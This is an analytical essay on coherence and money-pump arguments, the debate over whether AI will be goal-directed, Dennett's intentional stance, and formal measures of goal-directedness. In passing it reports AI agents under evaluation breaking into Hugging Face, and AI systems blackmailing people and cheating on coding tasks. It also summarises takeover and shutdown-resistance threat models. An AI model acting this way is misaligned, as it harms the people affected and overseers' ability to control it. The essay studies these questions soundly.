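In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which she prefers to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each $500 raise matters less to her than the lost prestige. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the lost prestige. The dean charges her $20 per swap to trade the full professorship for the assistant one, the assistant one for the associate one, and the associate one for the full one. She prefers each new offer to the one she gives up, yet she ends up with her original offer and $60 less.

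She can protect herself if she knows the dean's plan. She foresees that she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead back to her original offer. She therefore stops after the first, with a job she prefers to that offer even after paying $20.

Gustafsson's improved version works even against someone with foresight. The dean announces three offers in advance and says that the first one she accepts will be final. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship for free, and if she refuses that too, the assistant professorship for free. She would accept the last offer, so at the second she would be choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. She therefore expects to end up as an associate professor if she refuses to pay. She would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so she pays,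 although she could have kept the job for free by refusing all three offers.

She could still escape by treating "full professor, having paid for what was free" as a different and worse outcome. Gustafsson blocks this with a rule that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. The rule suits his purpose of showing that cyclic preferences are irrational, but it is less useful for prediction, since a real agent may draw distinctions it ought not to draw.

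### Shah's objection and Fernandez's reply

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the argument's conclusion excludes no behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards it for whatever it does, and so does a system that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither gathers resources or resists shutdown, and nobody can exploit them, because they don't seem to want anything they could lose. If every system counts as an expected-utility maximizer, we learn nothing about whether a future AI is dangerous by calling it one.

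Shah also considered a universe that an AI could predict perfectly. The AI would face no gambles there, so most of the axioms would be irrelevant, and the only remaining requirement would be that its preferences are transitive. Yet the case for worrying about AI shouldn't depend on whether the universe is predictable, and it would be strange if catastrophe followed from transitivity alone. Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, and he did not conclude that advanced AI will be safe. But he saw this as a prediction about people and their methods, which no theorem about preferences can establish.

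Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but argued that it missed a connection. We can model the twitching robot as a maximizer, but a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well and is much shorter than one that models the whole world and looks for the action with the highest utility. Modelling a chess program as a maximizer works better, because asking what would win the game is far easier than working through the code by hand. Fernandez proposed that a system seems goal-directed to us when modelling it as a maximizer is our best way of predicting it.

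This gives the claim content, because the maximizer model has to predict better than a baseline model. Shah replied that it also makes goal-directedness depend on how much the observer knows. Some of his relatives treat their laptops as if they had goals. This may be the best model his relatives have, but it gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. It matters whether the goal model is accurate in new situations or is only the best an ignorant observer can manage.

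### A force towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace replied that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. An agent that wastes things it wants has a reason to revise its preferences. Its designers, or a training process that selects for success, may also revise them, and more coherent agents may outcompete it.

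On this view, the pressure depends on what is going on inside the agent. Grace imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they agree. Similarly, a software assistant might buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accept $1 off for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. Some utility function fits these purchases, but if the assistant values gym access and money and weighs them inconsistently, it still has a reason to change.

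Grace expects such changes to be modest. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will then waste less effort working against itself, so Grace guesses that becoming coherent usually makes a creature more goal-directed. The strength of the pressure toward coherence is unknown. Grace notes that it hasn't stopped humans from making the Allais choices, even after hundreds of thousands of years.

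In the comments on Grace's essay, Grace and Shah found that they mostly agreed. A system *weakly* has goals if it has some drive towards something at least some of the time, and *strongly* has them if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence pressure may turn weak goals into strong ones, but it doesn't give goals to a system that has none. AI Impacts likewise concludes that there is "non-zero pressure" towards coherence if a system is already minimally goal-directed. This weak claim is hard to refute, because whenever a system stays incoherent, its defenders can say the pressure was too small.

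Richard Ngo instead thought the main gap was that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. If we define preferences by behaviour, Shah's objection applies again, and nobody has given a satisfactory definition in terms of an agent's internal workings. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

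Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theorem showing doctors how to prioritize patients by health points would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it might help with that task but said it would not help with designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and metabolism. By this analogy, utility could summarize an AI system's choices well without being much help in understanding how the system works or building a safe one.

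### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley challenged the argument's starting claim, that agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. He went through the theorems that defenders often cite for this claim and found that none of them shows it.

| Result | What it shows | Why it isn't enough |
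|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility | They don't mention losses from violating the axioms |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions work like probabilities | It also concerns only beliefs |
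| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximize expected utility under some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Money pumps connect preferences with losses, but Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley concentrated on completeness. An agent violates completeness if it has a *preferential gap* between two options, which differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg.

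A money pump can exploit this gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It had no preference against either swap, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent may keep the album but may not swap it for the egg alone.

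Thornley also showed that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and plans ahead. Suppose such an agent can take A or go on to a choice between B and C. It will turn down A only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires the agent to choose C. But C can't be worse than B, because by transitivity it would then be worse than A too, and the agent would have taken A.

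Gustafsson holds that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still available, so options the agent turned down earlier shouldn't matter. Thornley replies that, whether or not rationality requires this, advanced AI systems needn't obey it, and that remembering what they turned down would protect them from losses.

Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of behaviour that is incoherent but not dominated, and added that passing up free money also counts as being dominated. Another participant answered that an agent with a preferential gap between an apple and a banana could still choose to swap its apple for a banana and $10,000. Charlie Steiner and Lucius Bushnaq raised a more serious difficulty. They argued that decision theory is about outward behaviour, and that an agent that sticks to its past choices will increasingly look as if it has complete preferences. Thornley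 replied with the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, we should expect it to stop, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it has no reason to. We can't tell from its choices alone which it cares about.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. In their example, two people choose a pizza together and each can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But one vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and the other vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Both would gain from a contract in which each gives up a veto with some probability. The probabilities are chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni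 more often and mushroom less often. A single agent with the same mixture of preferences could commit itself in the same way.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument, including that the two people must agree about which offers are likely and that they plan ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. Thornley objected that the argument covers only agents that veto swaps without planning ahead, and agents with his policy avoid dominated strategies without completing their preferences. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

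### Versions that could fail

Riley Harris's summary of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales lists three claims that would let us predict AI behaviour from coherence: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximizers do. Bales rejects all three. Narrower versions of the argument are more promising because they specify what the agent values.

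In Yudkowsky's essay, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she wants apples at all, she has wasted 3, however much she values oranges. The essay also describes a hospital administrator with $100 million who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he wastes nothing, some price per life should separate the options he accepts from those he rejects, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life but refuses $10,000 of hygiene training that would save 100, no single price per life is consistent with both choices.

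A prediction about AI could take the same form, naming the resources or states of the world that the system should value, the training that should make it value them, and the trend to expect. For instance, one could predict that agents rewarded for completing projects within a budget will waste less of the budget on dominated trades as training continues, even on unfamiliar kinds of project. The prediction would fail if waste stayed level. If waste fell only on familiar projects, a baseline model in which the agents learn separate good habits would explain the result just as well.

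Defenders of the coherence argument already expect training to push agents towards coherence. Reinforcement learning usually scores an agent on what it achieves, so strategies that go in circles score badly, and so would a preference for circular trades. One defender uses this to explain why AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating were able to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents did work effectively towards something. But the explanation came after the event, and it relies on how developers trained the agents, which is the kind of extra premise that Shah said the argument needed.

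Even if the prediction about waste succeeded, it would not show that the agents are dangerous, since an agent can manage a budget perfectly while pursuing a modest goal. Alex Turner has proved that, for most reward functions drawn at random in a certain way, far-sighted optimal agents tend to keep more options open, which often means gaining power. Whether this result applies to a trained system depends on whether its goals resemble those random reward functions.

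### The charge that the case for catastrophe is unfalsifiable

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) make the same complaint about the wider case for AI catastrophe. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that training with current methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that once the systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and his co-authors object that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that we can test on earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then said that their theory had been compatible with this all along.

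The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in continued AI development. They are open about this conflict, and their essay begins by saying that their own critics think their work will destroy the world. The conflict is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Barnett had made a similar charge before, and one defender of the pessimists replied that falsifiability is relative to a rival view. The defender argued that the pessimists' predictions differed from those of people who thought AI would remain a mere tool. They didn't differ from those of optimists who also expected powerful, unified agents, so neither group's predictions could be tested against the other's. Another participant objected that falsifiability in the usual sense depends on what a theory itself rules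 out, regardless of its rivals.

One commentator conceded that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but pointed out that they could still be true. Another argued that success in controlling weak systems was never in dispute, because the book's claim is about the first system powerful enough to defeat humanity, and there will be no second try if we fail to control that one. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power, where developers can find problems and correct them.

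The charge is partly right. "Alien preferences" fits too many kinds of misbehaviour to be a good prediction until someone says what such preferences would and wouldn't lead current systems to do. But the critics also say that the theory most naturally predicts that we'd catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. If that counts against the theory, the theory has some testable content. When Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI systems blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks or praising Hitler, the critics attribute the behaviour to "human drives". That explanation is no stricter than "alien preferences", because almost any misbehaviour has some human precedent.

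The disagreement about intermediate systems is easier to test. If developers can make AI safe by trial and error, corrections that work on one generation of models should mostly keep working on the next, more capable one. Repeated failures would be evidence against Barnett and his co-authors. If the corrections kept working, that would be evidence against pessimists who expected them to break down gradually, but not against those who expect them to fail only at the final step.

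## What does ascribing beliefs and goals to a system predict?

Fernandez's predictive test for goal-directedness resembles a bolder view that Daniel Dennett had defended since 1971. In *True Believers* (1981), reprinted in his book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett argued that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view, having beliefs is just being predictable in this way. The view has content only if some systems fail the test, and at first sight they all pass.

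### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. In the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but we need physics to predict what it will do if someone pumps it full of liquid helium. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals, given its beliefs.

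Dennett's recurring example is a chess-playing computer, as the philosopher Stephen Stich notes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981). A physicist could in principle predict its next move by tracing the energy through its circuits, but the calculation would be too much for anyone to carry out. A programmer who knew exactly how the program worked could predict the move by stepping through it. Everyone else can ask what a good move would be, given the position, which takes some knowledge of chess and none of computers.

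Ascribing beliefs and goals to a chess computer often predicts a short list of moves rather than a single one. Dennett estimates that using this approach, the intentional stance, can usually eliminate about 90% of the legal moves. Selten's measure scores a prediction by taking the fraction of the time it is right and subtracting its area, the fraction of legal moves it allows. If there are 40 legal moves and the stance leaves 4, its area is 0.1. If the computer plays one of those four 80% of the time, the stance scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Predicting only that the computer will make a legal move scores 1 − 1 = 0, because that prediction is always right but allows every legal move.

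### Making an intentional prediction

The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do.

The predictor can't choose beliefs and desires to suit herself, because she must ascribe the ones the system ought to have, and Dennett gives rules for both. She should ascribe every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. For example, she should assume that a man who watched someone load a gun knows it is loaded. To ascribe a false belief, she needs a special account of how he came to hold it. That account will consist mostly of true beliefs, such as his belief that a clever friend with no wish to deceive him told him so. The basic human desires are for things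 like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and people also want whatever they think is the best means to these. Bizarre or self-destructive desires also need a special explanation. The predictor starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and "revises downward as circumstances dictate".

In one of Dennett's examples, an observer hears Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The observer infers what the caller believes and wants, and predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. This prediction is risky, and the observer settles all the auxiliary assumptions before the car arrives.

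### The lectern

The procedure also seems to work on furniture. Dennett considered the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. If that is enough to make the lectern a believer, everything is one. (McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a mathematical version of this: every system fits some ascription of beliefs and goals, though possibly a trivial one.)

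Dennett replies that ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. But anyone who stops thinking of the chess computer as trying to win must either do much more work to predict its moves or give up predicting them. The test is therefore whether the intentional stance predicts better than the baselines, which are the physical and design stances, or predicts as well with much less effort.

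The comparison is essential because the lectern scores very well without it. The lectern could have ended up anywhere in the room, so the prediction that it will stay where it is rules out almost every possible outcome and is always right. This prediction would get a nearly perfect score on Selten's measure, just as the prediction that dead cells do not tumble scored well.

We can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder, but an engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing from this. Little about the device makes its states beliefs about temperature, since the same device could be connected to a water tank or a train and regulate the water level or the speed. A device that could also see shivering people, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and shop around for fuel could do far fewer other jobs. Dennett treats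 the difference as one of degree and accepts the thermostat as a minimal case. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule that allows intentional concepts only where they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. This would exclude thermostats, presumably because one simple mechanism already unifies everything they do.

### What the Martian misses

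If the test for beliefs is whether ascribing them improves prediction, then whether something has beliefs seems to depend on how much the observer already knows. Shah raised this objection with the example of his relatives and their laptops, and the philosopher Robert Nozick had put an extreme version of it to Dennett decades earlier. In Nozick's version, Martians can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and so predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance. They would predict no better by treating brokers as people who want things, so to them we would seem to have no beliefs.

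Dennett answers that the observer chooses the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motion of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have behaved the same. The Martians would miss what these events have in common, which is that somebody ordered 500 shares. They would also need an enormous calculation to predict that the car will arrive in Mrs. Gardner's drive, including the moment when the driver brakes at an intersection five miles away and avoids a collision. The observer in the kitchen makes the same prediction without any of this, which would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

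The Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled differently, so they seem to lack only a summary, not any facts. But whether behaviour *can* be summarized so briefly is itself a fact about the behaviour, even if nobody needs the summary.

### Patterns with errors in them

Dennett made this idea more precise in *Real Patterns* (1991). He had a computer print six pictures, each with 10 rows of 90 dots. In every row, the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to make five black squares. It also added random errors, more in some pictures than in others. Transmitting such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the squares and then listing the exceptions often takes fewer. On Dennett's account, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has discovered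 it.

The saving depends on the errors. If each dot has a probability p of being the wrong colour, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the squares adds a little to each figure. With 25% errors, the squares are still visible, though describing them saves less than a fifth of the bits. With 50% errors, describing them saves nothing, and Dennett thinks we should hesitate to say the pattern is still there, even though the same program produced it.

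We can often predict well enough without accounting for the exceptions. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot by assuming that the squares will continue, and accepts a fairly high rate of error. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones regards as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each bet. Both can get rich, so both have found real patterns. Which method is better depends on how much they lose on each error and how much work the calculation takes.

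The intentional stance is like Jones's method. Dennett's most extreme example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about how many of their eight neighbours are on. One could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its next move without error by applying the rule to a few trillion cells a few hundred thousand times, or she could work out the best move in her head and sometimes be wrong.

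A short description of past data is not a prediction. There are endless ways to divide a finite set of data into pattern and noise, and some will look good by luck. The bets matter because they are about data that nobody has seen yet.

### Can a failed prediction always be repaired?

Suppose Mrs. Gardner's caller arrives without any wine. The observer can say that he did not hear her, that he thought there was some at home, or that he wanted to annoy her. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett acknowledges that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person did not know, or adjust what we think he wants, before we question his rationality. This is the Duhem–Quine problem applied to minds, and it threatens to make the stance compatible with any behavior.

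Dennett replies that repairs become unmanageable. In his example, an interpreter defends a failed account of a woman's behaviour by saying that she didn't know a gun was loaded, then that she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, then that some fantasy led her to do so, and so on. Each excuse lengthens the intentional description, which was attractive because it was short. A repair also has testable consequences. If the caller is hard of hearing, he should mishear other things, and the repair fails if he doesn't.

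This answers the objection only if someone counts the failed predictions. Dennett lets interpreters dismiss some failures as noise, and he accepts that two interpretations of the same person could do equally well for years yet disagree about crucial cases, such as whether she will take her own life. He thinks there might then be no fact about which was right. It therefore usually takes many failures to refute an interpretation. If an interpreter allows in advance for 5 errors in 100 predictions and makes 30, her interpretation is refuted, unless she raises the allowance afterwards.

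### People who reason badly

Stich objected that the stance assumes rationality and people are not ideally rational. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change. A predictor who assumed the boy was perfectly rational would have to say that he either thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is cheating. Stich's own first thought is that the boy isn't very good at arithmetic yet.

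Perfect rationality also requires too much knowledge. In another of Stich's examples, an engineer called Oscar failed to halt an operation that caused an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a danger sign, but nobody could have known of the implication until a mathematician proved the necessary theorem six months later. An ideally rational Oscar would have believed the equation and stopped the operation. Evolution does not guarantee rationality either, since natural selection favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food may hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous and live longer as a result.

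Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. On what he calls the hard line, intentional description breaks down when people are irrational, and we have to switch to another stance. Stich thinks this is plainly wrong about ordinary mistakes, which we routinely describe in terms of belief. On the soft line, we start with an ideal agent and then add particular limits of memory or reasoning. Dennett doubted this approach, comparing a fixed permissible level of error to a chess rule that allows a certain number of illegal moves. He later granted that we correct our ascriptions using what we learn about people from experience, but insisted that these corrections rest on a framework of rationality. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a related point in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), arguing that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories.

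The soft line is the better reply, and it can produce testable claims. If the boy is bad at sums, he should sometimes give too much change, and he should make more mistakes when the sums are harder. If he is cheating, the errors should favour him. Watching an afternoon's sales could show either account to be wrong. But the prediction about harder sums comes mostly from what we know about how children learn arithmetic, and very little from the assumption that the boy is rational. Stich would go further and drop the ideal of rationality altogether. He thinks we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, which would explain why we understand familiar mistakes easily and struggle with bizarre ones.

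### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that behaves intelligently with nothing like thought inside it. Out of every conversation that people could type in an hour, a large team of programmers picks those in which one party always responds sensibly, and stores them all. Each time a user types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything.

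Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, but his example is also a problem for Dennett's account of belief. We could predict the machine's replies, at least roughly, from what Aunt Bertha believes and wants, so by Dennett's test the machine would seem to have beliefs.

According to Block, Dennett replied that intelligence has to avoid a combinatorial explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources a task requires. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett accepted an amended definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion.

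Block answered that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to cover every possible machine, including ones nobody could build. He also pointed out that the amendment concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. He is right about this, and it counts against the claim that being a believer is just a matter of being predictable.

The predictive claim survives, since Aunt Bertha's beliefs would still help us to predict the machine. Predictive success can even tell us something about the inside of a system when we combine it with other facts. A device that fits in a room and can talk sensibly about anything for an hour is not using a complete table, because the table would not fit. It doesn't follow that the device has a separate internal state for each belief. Dennett treats that as a further hypothesis, which he thought worth pursuing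 but far from certain. (Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose looking inside from the start, to check whether a system's states change as consistent beliefs would.)

### What the user of the stance is claiming

Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a system claims that ascribing beliefs and goals to it predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do, for certain observers with a certain amount of effort to spend. The claim is true of a good chess program when the observer is a club player with a minute to think. It is false of a program that picks legal moves at random, because looking for good moves would not help the player predict it. It is also false of the good program when the observer is a programmer who can run a copy and read off its next move. Anyone can check these claims by having the player and the programmer write down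 their predictions in advance.

The claim could turn out to be false even of people. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to describe human behaviour so much better that we will stop talking about beliefs and desires, at least in science. Dennett agrees that neuroscience will predict details that we treat as noise when we take the intentional stance. But he argues that it could replace the stance only if people could make its predictions with a manageable amount of effort, and he offers to discuss betting odds with anyone who expects that to happen.

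## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Dennett left the comparison between stances informal, but it is a comparison of their predictions, which we can quantify. Since 2018, several groups have proposed ways to test for or calculate goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of a stated goal explains or predicts a system's behaviour. The proposals differ in what the researcher has to know beforehand and in which baseline model the goal-based model has to outperform.

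### A mouse and a piece of cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. The researcher starts with a causal model, which specifies what the mouse decides and how its decision affects whether it gets the cheese. She also picks a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

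A utility function doesn't tell us how often the mouse will make mistakes, so the researcher needs an auxiliary assumption about errors. For every level of success the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. In this example, such a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β says how strongly the utility function guides it. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets the cheese more and more reliably. A negative β makes it avoid the cheese.

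The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

max over β of E[log P_β(decision | what the mouse sees) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of options and E is an average over the mouse's actual behaviour. If there are several decisions, the terms are added up. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, or about 0.69, which makes the predicted probability 80% too. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the gain is 0.19 nats.

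| Share of trips towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

We can read the score as evidence for the goal model over random movement. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, each trip doubles the odds in favour of the goal model. If it goes there 80% of the time, a typical trip multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, but twenty trips multiply them by nearly 50. A score of 0 counts against the goal. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable.

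The bottom rows of the table look odd because a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. Anyone who disagrees can make the score negative for mice that do worse than chance. Even without that change, the hypothesis rules out indifference to the cheese.

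They also scored simulated agents on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. An optimal agent scored 37.8 nats for the reward it was pursuing. When the goal grew from one square to three, the score fell to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. Selten's measure similarly penalises allowing many outcomes.

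The score fell further, to 2.4, when an agent with the original one-square goal acted at random 10% of the time. Yet a utility function that the researchers fitted to this agent's behaviour with a small neural network scored 26.1. The score for the original goal was probably low because the model assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a low score can mean that the researcher has the wrong account of the agent's errors, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

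When researchers don't know the goal, they can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. If the class includes functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class contains Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for following that policy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let researchers define utility over other things, such as where the mouse ends up.

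The score also can't separate ends from means. If a decision affects a distant target only through some intermediate state, the system provably scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target. A mouse that walks to the right-hand square to get the cheese will score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese.

### Goals against mechanisms

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a steel ball that rolls towards a magnet hidden under the cheese would score 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a stronger baseline. They call a system a *device* if we describe it directly by how its inputs lead to its outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by the function it optimizes. Anything can be described either way, so they ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour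 more probable.

Their observer needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a list of candidate goals and a list of candidate mechanisms. If she starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the average probability that the goal-seeking models assign to the behaviour, and D is the same for the mechanical ones. A probability near 0 counts against calling the system an agent.

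They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach a particular balloon, with an unknown error rate. Each device chose the next move based on the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. There are 24 combinations of these inputs and four possible moves, so even without errors there are hundreds of trillions of such devices. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path in nats, so a lower number means that the hypothesis gives the path a higher probability.

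| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy path favours it even more, by roughly 100,000 to 1, because it is longer and the balloon is hard to reach by accident.

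The method classified the random path as a device with 92% probability. But an observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of a quarter would have a log loss of 100 × log 4 = 138.6, which is lower than that of either the device or the agent description. The classification therefore means only that the device models predicted the path slightly less badly than the agent models did.

The classification also depends on which goals are on the list. A triangle that followed the walls was clearly classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but their list included only balloons as goals. Another triangle set off for the magenta balloon and then turned back to the green one. The negative log-probability of its path, where lower means a better fit, was 64.5 nats for a device, 92.1 for an agent with one fixed goal, and 30.3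 for an agent that could change its goal. The auxiliary assumption that goals can change therefore reversed the result from device to agent, even though the model assigns each change a low probability.

Outside a toy grid, the observer needs a way to weigh all possible mechanisms. She could consider every computer program and give shorter ones more weight. But then a single program that plans for any given goal also counts as a device, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length to the description, however much behaviour we observe. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite problem, because the penalty doesn't count the time their agents spend planning, and everything may start to look like an agent. They propose to compensate by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. These are reasonable choices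 about the observer's starting assumptions, but she can't determine them from the behaviour.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison uses only a system's actual behaviour. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

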